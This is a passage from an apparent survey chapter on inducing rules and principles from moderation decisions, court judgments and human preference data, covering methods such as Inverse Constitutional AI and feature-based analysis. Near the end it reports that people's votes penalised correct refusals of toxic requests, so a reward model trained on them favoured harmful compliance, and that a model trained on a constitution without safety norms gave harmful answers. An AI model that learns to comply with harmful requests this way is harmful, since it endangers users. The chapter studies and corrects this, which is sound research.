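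People also disagree more about implicit rules. In a pilot on 20 sets, the researchers divided the number of rules that both annotators listed by the number that either listed. The result was 0.87–0.90 for explicit rules but only 0.55–0.57 for implicit ones. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.56 means that each annotator found about 72% of the other's rules. A realistic ceiling for implicit rules may therefore be nearer 72% than 100%, and Claude's 43% looks less poor against that ceiling.

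### Inducing, verifying and inducing again

The induce-and-verify loop adapts the iterative refinement that Qiu and colleagues had tried on artificial rules. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the judgments and proposes rules.
2. The model checks each rule against the set and keeps those that apply to more than half of the judgments.
3. The model reads the judgments again, along with the rules it has kept, and proposes rules that aren't on the list yet.
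4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no new rule passes or the loop reaches its limit.

All five models that used the loop recovered more rules of both kinds than they did with a direct prompt. DeepSeek-V3's gains were large, but its precision fell from 62.8% to 57.0%. The paper doesn't explain the fall, but it may come from the loop's design. Step 3 prompts the model for rules it left out the first time, which are likely to be weaker guesses. Step 2 filters them poorly because it only checks whether a rule fits most of the cases. "A defendant who cooperates with the court may receive a lighter sentence" would pass on many sets of criminal judgments, whether or not it matched anything in the reference.

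If each correct rule matches exactly one reference rule, the published percentages imply that DeepSeek-V3 wrote roughly 1,070 rules when prompted directly and 1,500 with the loop. By the same estimate, only a little over 40% of the extra rules were correct. Some of the others may be real regularities that the annotators didn't list, since the annotators often disagreed. With the loop, precision also fell slightly for Qwen 2.5 72B, but it rose for the other three models.

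A more basic problem is that the check can't detect a rule that is too broad. All the judgments in a set cite the same articles, so the set has no examples like the forum's "keep" posts to show what a rule should exclude. A rule that covers arson and many other acts would still fit every arson case. To catch it, someone would have to add judgments in which the court decided that the rule did not apply.

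More judgments of the same kind don't solve this. When sets grew from five towards ten judgments, models generally recovered more of the reference rules, but a smaller share of the rules they wrote was correct. Fan and colleagues think the models were probably writing more rules that were broad or inaccurate.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step had the opposite effect to the loop. Its rules became more reliable, but it recovered only about half as many implicit ones. Operators could use the loop to collect suggestions that a person will check, and the step-by-step prompt when nobody will check the rules.

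### Broad rules and invented rules

Fan and colleagues say the models' main faults are overgeneralizing and inventing rules. Their detailed example of invention comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Given the set of arson cases, it produced three rules unrelated to arson: a driver who fails to take reasonable care may bear more responsibility, people who owe taxes must pay in full and on time, and theft is forbidden.

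The model copied these rules from the prompt, which explained the required format with illustrations about a careless driver, a taxpayer and a thief. Moderators would spot a tax rule in a forum policy at once, but they might miss a copied rule that sounded plausible. If the forum's prompt illustrated the format with "Remove posts that advertise goods for sale", and that sentence turned up in the induced policy, a moderator could easily accept it, although none of the eight posts supports it. It is therefore worth asking which cases each rule came from.

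After fine-tuning on about 4,500 other sets, the same small model mostly stopped inventing rules. It wrote rules about arson, surrender and compensation, but two of them were subtly flawed. It gave the penalty for arson as up to three years in prison, with three to ten years for serious cases, whereas the reference rule gives three to ten years. It also wrote that defendants who surrender or confess may get leniency, but left out the 20–40% reduction. These flaws are more dangerous for an auditor than the tax rule, because only someone who knew the law would notice the first, and the second leaves the rule too vague to predict a sentence.

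Fine-tuning also made Ministral 8B outperform every larger model, with an F1 of 73.2 compared with 66.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may have learned what kind of rule the annotators considered worth writing down, and in how much detail, rather than become better at reading judgments. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rules in the training sets, and the annotators' guidelines followed the prompts it had used, so fine-tuning could teach these expectations more fully than a direct prompt. One case can support rules at many levels of generality, so knowing the expected level would help a good deal.

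### What Reddit moderators removed

Each community on Reddit has its own rules and volunteer moderators. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (*Decoding the Rule Book*, 2025) studied 97 of these communities, using comments from 2016 and 2017. They tested whether ChatGPT could predict which comments the moderators had removed, and compared it with small neural networks trained on each community's past decisions. The last column of the table shows AUC, the chance that a system rates a removed comment as more likely to be removed than one the moderators left up.

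| What the system knew | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, nothing about the community | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, the community's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, the community's official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Network trained on past decisions, reading whole comments | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Network trained on past decisions, reading three words at a time | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The official rules didn't help ChatGPT on average, and all its scores are poor. Moderators had removed half of the comments in the dataset, so a program that always answered "removed" would get an F1 of 0.67. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are things like abuse and spam, which ChatGPT recognizes without the rules. They also suggest that nobody could infer the moderators' criteria for the other violations from the official rules.

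The comparison isn't quite fair to the rules, though. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the community's name, they asked whether moderators would delete the comment, but when they gave it the rules, they asked whether those rules prohibited the comment. A moderator may delete a comment that the rules allow, in which case the correct answer to the second question counts as a mistake. The researchers also don't say when they collected the rules, which may be newer than the comments.

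The rules did help in some communities. F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.48 in a fantasy football community and from 0.57 to 0.70 in a video game community. The networks trained on past decisions still scored much higher, at 0.82 and 0.85.

ChatGPT's results are old, but newer systems also often misapply official rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* reports a test on large Reddit communities in which a model called Jev-compact had to name the broken rule or say that there was none. When given all the community's rules, it was correct on 43.9% of violations and 63.2% of acceptable content. The average of the two, 53.6%, is barely better than the 50% that a system would get by never reporting a violation. When given only some of the rules, chosen by retrieval, it was correct on 28.7% of violations and 87.6% of acceptable content.

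### From scored phrases to rules

In the Reddit study, Kim and colleagues trained each network to predict removals by scoring two parts of a comment separately and adding the results. Each network could therefore also score a phrase on its own, and the researchers used this to rate phrases of one to nine words by how strongly they suggested removal in each community.

The results are lists of scored phrases, not sentences, and a person has to interpret them. In the fantasy football community, "thinking about starting" and "should I use" had unusually high scores. The researchers connected these phrases with an official rule against individual threads about a member's own team. But they couldn't confirm that the comments broke the rule, because the data didn't show whether the comments had appeared in threads where such questions were allowed.

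In the video game community, "San Francisco" and "Utah" had high scores, which the researchers took to mean that its moderators were especially strict about off-topic comments. The names of some games and companies also had high scores. The researchers read the comments containing them and found that moderators had often removed them for criticizing game companies. No official rule that the researchers mention covers this. A model that induced the rule "Remove comments that criticize game companies" would have correctly described a practice that members would not have guessed from the official rules.

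A phrase score can also lead to a rule nobody intended. The researchers had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for "moderator". Of the 60 networks they tested, 16 marked all 50 comments for removal. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod", which looks like strong evidence that these communities don't tolerate talk about moderators.

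The dataset exaggerates how often moderators remove comments that mention them, because half of all its comments are removed ones, compared with only about 5% on Reddit as a whole. Nine removed comments for every one kept in the dataset correspond to nine for every 19 on the real site, a removal rate of about 32%. That is still high, but moderators would have left most such comments up, so the rule "Remove comments that mention the moderators" would be wrong more often than right. An operator who supplies equal numbers of "keep" and "remove" cases, as the cycling forum did, should expect the same distortion.

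### Policy text or past decisions

On random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 did about as well with past decisions (F1 of 0.59) as with the written policy (0.60). The test set was too small to separate the two, since only 2.7% of its 1,000 posts broke the rules and the gap amounts to roughly one extra false alarm. But the past decisions made Gemini and GPT-5.6 roughly three times as expensive and slowed Gemma 4 by a factor of about 6.5.

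Majumdar and colleagues didn't test induced rules. A third version of the experiment could have had a model write a policy from the past decisions and then used only that policy. If that version had scored near 0.6, operators could have matched the accuracy of examples with only a short text. The study shows that both sources contain useful information about the platform's norms, but not that a model can write a useful policy from past decisions.

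Two of its other results are relevant to what an induced rule should contain. First, models given only the names and short descriptions of the violations flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules, which state the scope of each violation and its exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A one-sentence induced rule resembles the short descriptions, so it may also lead models to flag too much, even if what it states is correct.

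The second concerns the choice of examples. The researchers compared typical examples of each violation with examples that closely resembled the post under review. Models did worse with the close matches and flagged too much, probably because the close matches were all violations. The harmless examples came from the accounts of verified organizations, so none of them was an acceptable post that resembled a violation. The sets of Chinese judgments also lack this kind of case.

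### A new rule for every post

Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, do have a model write rules from moderation cases, but it writes a separate rule for each post. The training has three stages:

1. For each labeled post, software finds similar posts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learns to discuss the post by comparing it with cases like these.
2. The trained model makes up comparable cases of its own. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads them together with the post and writes a rule.
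3. The small model trains again, this time on the rule, the comparable cases, an explanation and the verdict.

In use, the small model writes all four parts itself. The comparable cases are therefore not real precedents, and an operator can't look them up.

On a dataset with categories such as politics, gambling and bias, this method had an average F1 of 89.2. Fine-tuning without rules scored 83.9, and fine-tuning with rules that a model wrote from single posts scored 84.7. The written rule seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. When Mou and Wu left out the last stage, so that the model compared cases but wrote no rule, it still scored 88.0.

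Three people with moderation experience preferred these rules to rules written from single posts in 85% of 100 comparisons. The rules also raised a different model's F1 from 74.3 to 88.7. But this gain is hard to interpret, because the rule that the paper prints as an example is a verdict on one post. The post claimed that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination, and the rule was "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group due to unfair treatment." If many of the other rules are similar, the second model may have scored well because the rules contained the answer.

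Rules like this are not much use for auditing a policy. A moderator could read one to find out why a particular post was removed, but the forum with 10,000 posts a month would get 10,000 rules, and nothing in the method makes them consistent with each other. Mou and Wu also don't compare the rules with a written policy, so the experiment can't show how often the rules misstate it.

### Adding rules to an existing guideline

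Many operators already have a written policy with gaps, and they could use induction to fill those gaps instead of starting again. Two studies of medical text have tried this. In both, the task was to mark disease names in research abstracts as experts had, using the guidelines written for those experts.

In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o annotate text with and without annotation guidelines. F1 was 0.36 without the guidelines and 0.46 with them. GPT-4o then reviewed its own mistakes on a handful of abstracts and revised the guidelines, which raised F1 to 0.50. When a human expert revised the guidelines instead, using GPT-4o's report on its mistakes, F1 reached 0.58.

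*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) developed the procedure further. A model marks ten abstracts, and software finds its most common type of mistake. The model compares these mistakes with cases it got right, explains the difference, and writes a principle with a condition, an instruction and an exception. It works the principle into the guidelines and repeats the process until its score on the ten abstracts stops improving.

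One such rule required GPT-5 to mark each medical condition in a list, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy and rash", including lists that follow "characterized by". GPT-5 had often missed these conditions. On the ten abstracts, these omissions fell from seven to one, and five mistakes of another type also disappeared. But the change produced a false positive in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver". The rule was still too broad, even though it already had exceptions for general terms.

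On 100 other abstracts from the same collection, the original guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73, and the induced rules raised it to 0.76. Across three collections and three families of models, the induced rules added 0.01–0.03 over the original guidelines. Some of these gains could be chance, and for DeepSeek none was statistically significant. Ten abstracts may be too few. Still, most of the useful content came from the text people had written, which suggests that an operator with even a rough policy should give it to the proposer.

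Some conventions can't be inferred from the meaning of the words. In the disease collection, "tumor" counts as a disease because a standard medical vocabulary lists it as a synonym for "neoplasm". GPT-4o often left it unmarked, which may well fit a reasonable definition of disease. Examples can reveal such a convention only if they include the word.

### When the policy changes but the examples don't

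An operator may want to use both a written policy and past decisions, which works well enough when the two agree. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* uses codebooks for political texts to examine what happens when they conflict.

On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral 7B scored an F1 of 0.548 with the codebook alone and 0.774 when it could also read the 20 most similar labeled reports. Most of that improvement was possible without applying any rule, since a simple program that ignored the codebook and chose the most common label among the same 20 reports achieved 93% of it.

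As an earlier section described, models rarely follow definitions that the researchers have attached to different labels, but relabelling the examples to match makes a large difference. When every definition had a new label and the examples kept their old ones, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was below 0.03 on all three sets of texts. When the examples were relabelled too, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The models tested were small or older, and swapping all the labels is a much more drastic change than a normal policy edit. Even so, if the forum's moderators extend their rule to cover insults to outsiders, they should also find and relabel the old cases in which such insults stayed up. Otherwise the system may keep following the old verdicts, and a proposer that reads them may write the old rule again.

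### What counts as the right answer

Calling an induced rule wrong requires a standard for what it should have matched. The studies in this section used quite different standards.

| Test | What the researchers treated as correct |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules in Chinese judgments | law graduates' summaries of the statutes that the courts cited |
| Implicit rules in Chinese judgments | law graduates' view of what the judges did in most cases |
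| Reddit removals | whether moderators had removed the comment a day after it appeared |
| Bluesky posts | the researchers' own reading of Bluesky's policy |
| Disease names | experts' labels from an earlier annotation project |

The choice of which decisions to treat as correct can reverse a result. On random posts, Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of only 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation in the researchers' view, but it found only 12% of the violations. A rule that perfectly described Bluesky's enforcement would also have scored 0.22, and the researchers would have counted it as a bad rule. It would have scored 1 if they had treated Bluesky's decisions as correct.

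The researchers' standard is also not exactly Bluesky's official policy. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules that its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues gave the models rules from Hive, the company whose software automates some of the labels. The researchers found no violation in about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labeled, but they found violations in 35% of the unlabeled posts chosen for their similarity to labeled ones.

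Enforcement records contain conflicting decisions because moderators overrule each other and their software. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analyzed 4.3 million actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political, that publish their moderation logs. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions. Cases that involved a bot accounted for almost half of those actions. When a bot acted first and a person acted last, the bot had usually removed a comment and the person had restored it.

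Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the right answer. This is reasonable because it is the decision that stood, and moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience. But it hides the fact that the moderators disagreed. Exporting the first action instead would be worse, because many of the decisions would come from a word filter. A proposer might then recover the filter's word list and present it as the community's norm. The Reddit removals in the table have a milder version of this problem, because a comment that moderators restored after more than a day still counts as removed.

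Even a complete and accurate record may contain patterns that nobody would defend. Fan and colleagues note that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable crimes, although no statute requires it. Under their definition, this is an implicit rule. A model that wrote the rule down would describe the courts correctly, but a system that applied it would discriminate by sex. The removal of comments that criticize game companies is a less serious example of such a pattern.

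The right standard depends on what the operator wants the rule for. Someone who wants to know how a community is run should compare the rule with the enforcement record, and a rule that exposes an embarrassing habit is a success. Someone who wants a system to make future decisions should compare it with the norm that the moderators would endorse, which may differ from both the record and the official text. (How well moderators can state that norm is a question for a later section.)

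Suppose the cycling forum had an official policy against insults, but its moderators had also been removing polite complaints about themselves. The rule "Remove posts that insult another member or criticize the moderators" would match the record but contradict the policy. If the forum measured only agreement with past verdicts, the rule would get a perfect score, and the forum would adopt it. Measuring only agreement with the policy would lead the moderators to assume the second half was a model error and delete it, and they might never discuss their habit of removing complaints. It would be better to score the rule against both and have the moderators read the posts on which the two scores differ.

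## Principles extracted from people's preference judgments

Preference judgments are a very common kind of record, but nobody has written a policy for them, so an operator can score an induced rule only against past decisions. AI companies show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train models or to rank them on leaderboards. Each record contains the question, the two answers and the choice. The people choosing may have no rule in mind, so no text exists that could show an induced principle to be wrong. The main evidence is therefore reconstruction accuracy, meaning how well the principles predict the choices.

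Suppose the cycling forum adds an AI assistant that answers members' questions. The moderators compare pairs of draft answers and from each pair choose the one they would rather see posted, but they write no instructions for the assistant.

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why does my brake squeal? | "Clean the rotor. If braking feels weak, don't ride until a shop has checked it." | "Clean the rotor." |
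| 2. My tyre has a crack. Is that bad? | "Replace it before you ride again, because it could burst." | "It's probably fine." |
| 3. Which lube for winter? | "Wet lube." | "Perhaps wet lube, though dry lube has its fans and some people like wax." |
| 4. I crashed. Is my helmet OK? | "Replace it. It may not protect you again, even if it looks fine." | "Check it for cracks." |

### Inverse Constitutional AI

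In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges answers by a constitution that people have written. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the constitution. They state the problem as a formula:

find the c that maximizes agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a constitution and n is the largest number of principles it may contain. p_o are the original choices, and p_M(c) are the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Because the formula includes M, the score measures the principles and the model together, as Clifford and colleagues stress.

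Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so the researchers use an approximate method with five steps:

1. **Generate.** A model reads one choice at a time and writes several principles that might explain it, each in ten words or fewer. One prompt is neutral and another is for undesirable traits, because people sometimes favor an answer for a bad reason. The brake question might produce "Select the response that warns about a danger" and "Select the response that is longer".
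2. **Cluster.** Software converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones. "Warns about a danger" and "mentions a safety risk" would probably end up together.
3. **Subsample.** The software keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one answer or reports that the principle isn't relevant.
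5. **Filter.** The software drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

The table shows how four principles might do on the moderators' choices.

| Select the response that... | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warns about a danger | right | right | not relevant | right | 3 |
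| is longer | right | right | wrong | right | 2 |
| tells the rider to replace something | not relevant | right | not relevant | right | 2 |
| gives a firm answer | not relevant | right | right | not relevant | 2 |

If n is two, "warns about a danger" ranks first and the other three principles tie for second. The formula would pick "gives a firm answer" for the second place, because it is the only principle that gets the lube question right, and the two together reproduce all four choices. But the filter scores each principle separately, so it could just as easily pick "is longer". An optional extra step clusters the best principles again to make the list more varied, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

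### Tests with planted principles

To test the method, Findeis and colleagues first generated choices from known principles. Each dataset had three principles, with ten pairs of answers per principle. They then tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could reproduce the choices with and without the induced constitution. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Planted principles | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with the induced constitution |
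|---|---|---|
| prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| prefer false, useless and impolite answers | 0% | 84.4% |

The method tested each constitution on the same 30 choices that had produced it, so these figures don't show how well the constitutions would work on new cases. Five short sentences don't leave much room to memorize 30 choices, though. The researchers report that the induced principles often closely matched the planted ones, but they didn't count how often. This was the one test in which they could have measured misstatements directly, but the published figures measure only agreement.

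The number of principles also matters to an auditor. On the data about cats, colors and ice cream, constitutions limited to three principles reached only 75.0% agreement, and the researchers settled on five. When five principles are drawn from a norm with three, at least two must be duplicates, fragments or mistakes, and an auditor can't identify them from the agreement score.

The voting step was essential. Skipping testing and filtering and picking principles at random from the clusters lowered agreement from 86.7% to 51.7% on the first dataset and from 84.4% to 31.1% on the third. A model's plausible explanation of why someone made a choice is therefore poor evidence until it has been checked against other choices.

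### Original and reversed labels

Findeis and colleagues then used human judgments from AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, each labeled by four people. They took the majority choice for each pair, had GPT-4o write a constitution from 65 pairs, and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 72.6% of the choices without a constitution and 68.5% with one.

The second figure is decent, but it isn't evidence that the constitution helped. Training had already given GPT-4o preferences much like those of the people in the dataset, so a model that ignored the principles would have done slightly better than one that followed them.

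The researchers therefore reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. The full reversed set had 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing it. GPT-4o's default judgments agreed with 34% of the labels, and its judgments with the constitution agreed with 61%. In the smaller run, the figures were 27% and 66%. GPT-4o had no information about the reversal except the constitution when it judged the test pairs, so the improvement must have come from the constitution.

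It is less clear how much information the constitution's text carried. Swapping every one of GPT-4o's unaided choices would have matched about 66% of the reversed labels, more than the constitution did, so the single instruction "pick the worse answer" might have been enough. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may evoke an "opposite persona" that favors bad answers even where no principle applies. The test with cats and ice cream is better evidence that a constitution can convey specific content. Agreement there was 86.7% with the constitution, while swapping GPT-3.5 Turbo's unaided choices gave only 62.2%.

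A low score doesn't prove that the principles are bad, because the model applying them may not follow them well. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 54% on the full reversed set with constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

Most operators will have far fewer than 324 choices. In a trial with two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers, the researchers wrote a constitution of three principles for each user. One user had made 12 choices, and agreement with them rose from 83.3% to 93.1%. That is a gain of about one choice, measured on the same choices that produced the constitution, so principles drawn from this little data are better treated as suggestions.

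### Finding the differences before the preferences

Inverse Constitutional AI begins with a model's guess about why someone made a particular choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) begins with how the paired answers differ, ignoring the choices at first. It calls these differences *measurable* preferences, and calls the ones that predict what people chose *expressed* preferences.

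To find the differences, they compute an embedding for each answer and subtract one from the other. The result is 1,536 numbers that a reader can't interpret, so they then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as whether an answer has bullet points.

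GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. To check the description, a second model judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep a feature if these judgments correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain.

Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

probability that people prefer answer A = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

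Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. A positive β means that people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature. The γℓ term accounts for length separately, so that β isn't positive merely because people like long answers. On the forum, this would help to separate a preference for warnings about danger from a preference for longer answers.

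Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. The table covers the five datasets they discuss most. The table compares the features with a reward model, a language model trained to predict people's choices without explaining them. In the AUC columns, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | One feature | Effect on how often an answer wins |
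|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.716 | refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.789 | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM (often about contentious topics) | 0.671 | 0.722 | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
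| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.833 | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |

On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so a short list of differences can describe people's choices far better in some datasets than in others.

These scores were computed from the features' numerical values, but an auditor reads the written descriptions. The correlation between values and descriptions averaged only 0.33 across the seven datasets, and about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset passed the check. A description such as "refuses the user's request" may therefore predict choices less well than the feature it describes. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

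### Comparing the features with people's explanations

Some people in the Community Alignment dataset explained in writing why they preferred an answer. The method doesn't use these explanations, so the researchers could check its features against them. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive for that pair.

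The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the match is loose. Features unrelated to a pair matched a third of the explanations, probably because some descriptions, such as "directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions", fit much of what people say about good answers. Each explanation also had four chances to match. If those chances were independent, a single active feature would match about 21% of the time and a random one about 10%.

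The judge also had instructions to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match even if the person had written that they liked the discussion of AI. The 60.4% therefore shows that the features often concern the same subject as people's stated reasons, but not that a principle such as "prefer answers that don't discuss AI" gets the direction of the preference right.

Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices. By median rating, all 47 were "interpretable", meaning the rater thought it would be easy to decide whether an answer had the feature, and 41 were "helpful", meaning the rater would want to explore the feature further. Neither rating measures whether the feature explains anyone's choice, and nobody asked the raters to predict choices from the descriptions.

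Movva and colleagues compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method, taking the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and the other nine from the same method, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were included in the same analysis, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint analysis, with eight significant principles to four significant features.

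This measure penalizes repetitive lists, which is reasonable if somebody has to read them, but it doesn't show which list would help a model reproduce more of the choices. The two methods also differed in what they found. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as one about answering directly and specifically, and missed some narrow preferences with large effects, so an operator could reasonably run both methods.

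### A preference worth correcting

The most important preference the older method missed was against refusals on LMArena. About 16% of pairs differed in whether an answer refused the request, and refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. When the researchers read the pairs where this difference was strongest, they found that one model had correctly declined a toxic request while the other complied, and people nearly always chose the answer that complied. Some of the refusals in the dataset may still have been overcautious.

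Training a model on these choices will teach it that refusing is bad. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model must pick the best answer. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other abilities, such as math and following instructions, did not change significantly.

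The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers tested a reward model, not an assistant trained with it. Even so, the correction is a practical use of a descriptive rule. Each feature has a value for every pair, so the researchers could find the choices described by the rule "people prefer answers that don't refuse" and change them.

The induced principle correctly described what visitors to the site had chosen, but the researchers overruled those choices because they judged them unsafe.

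### When a principle predicts choices but doesn't explain them

A principle can predict people's choices because it describes their reason or because it is correlated with that reason. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. For example, one person wanted help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of these people placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

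These people probably wanted an answer to their question. The rule "Avoid mentioning sustainability" overlaps with that preference on the dataset's pairs, but it would favor the wrong response when someone asks how to cut a household's emissions. This overlap may not explain the whole effect, since the effect's size also varied with people's politics and country.

How researchers select the choices can create the same problem. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why people born in one region liked answers from the model Mistral 7B more than other people did. They took 30 pairs in which this group had chosen a Mistral answer over another model's. The induced principles favored concise answers and reproduced 77% of the choices, compared with 58% for GPT-4o without a constitution. But because Mistral wrote the preferred answer in every pair, any trait that distinguishes its answers would predict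 these choices well, whether or not anyone cared about it. Pairs in which the same people rejected a Mistral answer would have been a better test.

Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. Findeis and colleagues accept that their method can't show which principles people used, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it produces a constitution. In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitution included a principle that favored verbose or redundant answers, though the researchers doubt that anyone followed such a principle on purpose.

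Asking people for their reasons helps identify the principles behind their preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer answer asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the longer answer, writing that the first was a little snarky and that its request for English seemed dismissive. A model given only the annotator's choice might well infer a preference for detail.

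Bell and colleagues built a method that derives some principles from written reasons like this one and others from a survey about what values AI should follow. They showed 51 people the resulting constitution alongside one from Inverse Constitutional AI, and 41 preferred the new one. This doesn't show that reasons lead to more accurate principles, because half of the new constitution came from the survey, and the 51 people judged which list they liked, not which one explained the original choices. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, those from the new constitution had no advantage.

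Written reasons are also imperfect evidence, because people find it hard to describe their own reasoning accurately and their explanations are often short. A moderator may have chosen the longer answer about brakes for its length, then mentioned the warning because it sounded like a better reason. If a principle conflicts with someone's explanation, either could be wrong.

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to get a wider range of explanations for people's choices without asking anyone. They have language models take on different personas and debate each choice, then derive principles from the competing reasons. On two benchmarks of creative work, this predicted people's choices better on average than earlier methods that write principles, and language models preferred the resulting constitutions. A debate might well produce the explanation that an answer was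 snarky, where a single attempt would have mentioned only its length. But the debate adds no new evidence about the person who chose, and models' preference for a constitution is not evidence that it describes people correctly.

As with rules for removing posts, a better way to choose between two explanations is to test a case on which they disagree. The forum's moderators could compare a short answer that warns about a worn brake with a long one that doesn't.

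### Preferences the data can't reveal

A choice can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If every draft from the forum's assistant is polite, the moderators never choose between a polite answer and a rude one, so no method can learn from their choices that politeness matters to them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, reports that language models give such similar answers that existing datasets can't be used to learn people's preferences on two of the main dimensions along which values vary around the world. Using answers from several different models didn't solve the problem.

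How the answers differ depends on how researchers produce them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, researchers instructed one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice. A constitution induced from PRISM might therefore contain little about social justice even if the participants cared a great deal about it.

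Norms that models already follow are especially likely to be missing from principles extracted this way. Bell and colleagues searched two sets of texts for words related to several themes. One was the reasons people gave for choosing between answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset. The other was PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave, written before they talked to any model. Safety came up in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the descriptions, and fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. Part of the gap must come from the questions, because a survey about values invites people to mention fairness. But it also makes sense that people rarely mention safety when both answers are safe.

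The omission matters if someone uses the constitution to train a model that doesn't already follow those norms. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral 7B that had not yet been trained to be helpful or safe. One copy learned from a constitution that Inverse Constitutional AI had extracted from HelpSteer2, and the other learned from the researchers' own constitution. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers judged that 37% of the first copy's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the second's. The two copies did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. Every principle in the first constitution could have accurately described people's choices while the list as a whole still omitted the norms they took for granted.

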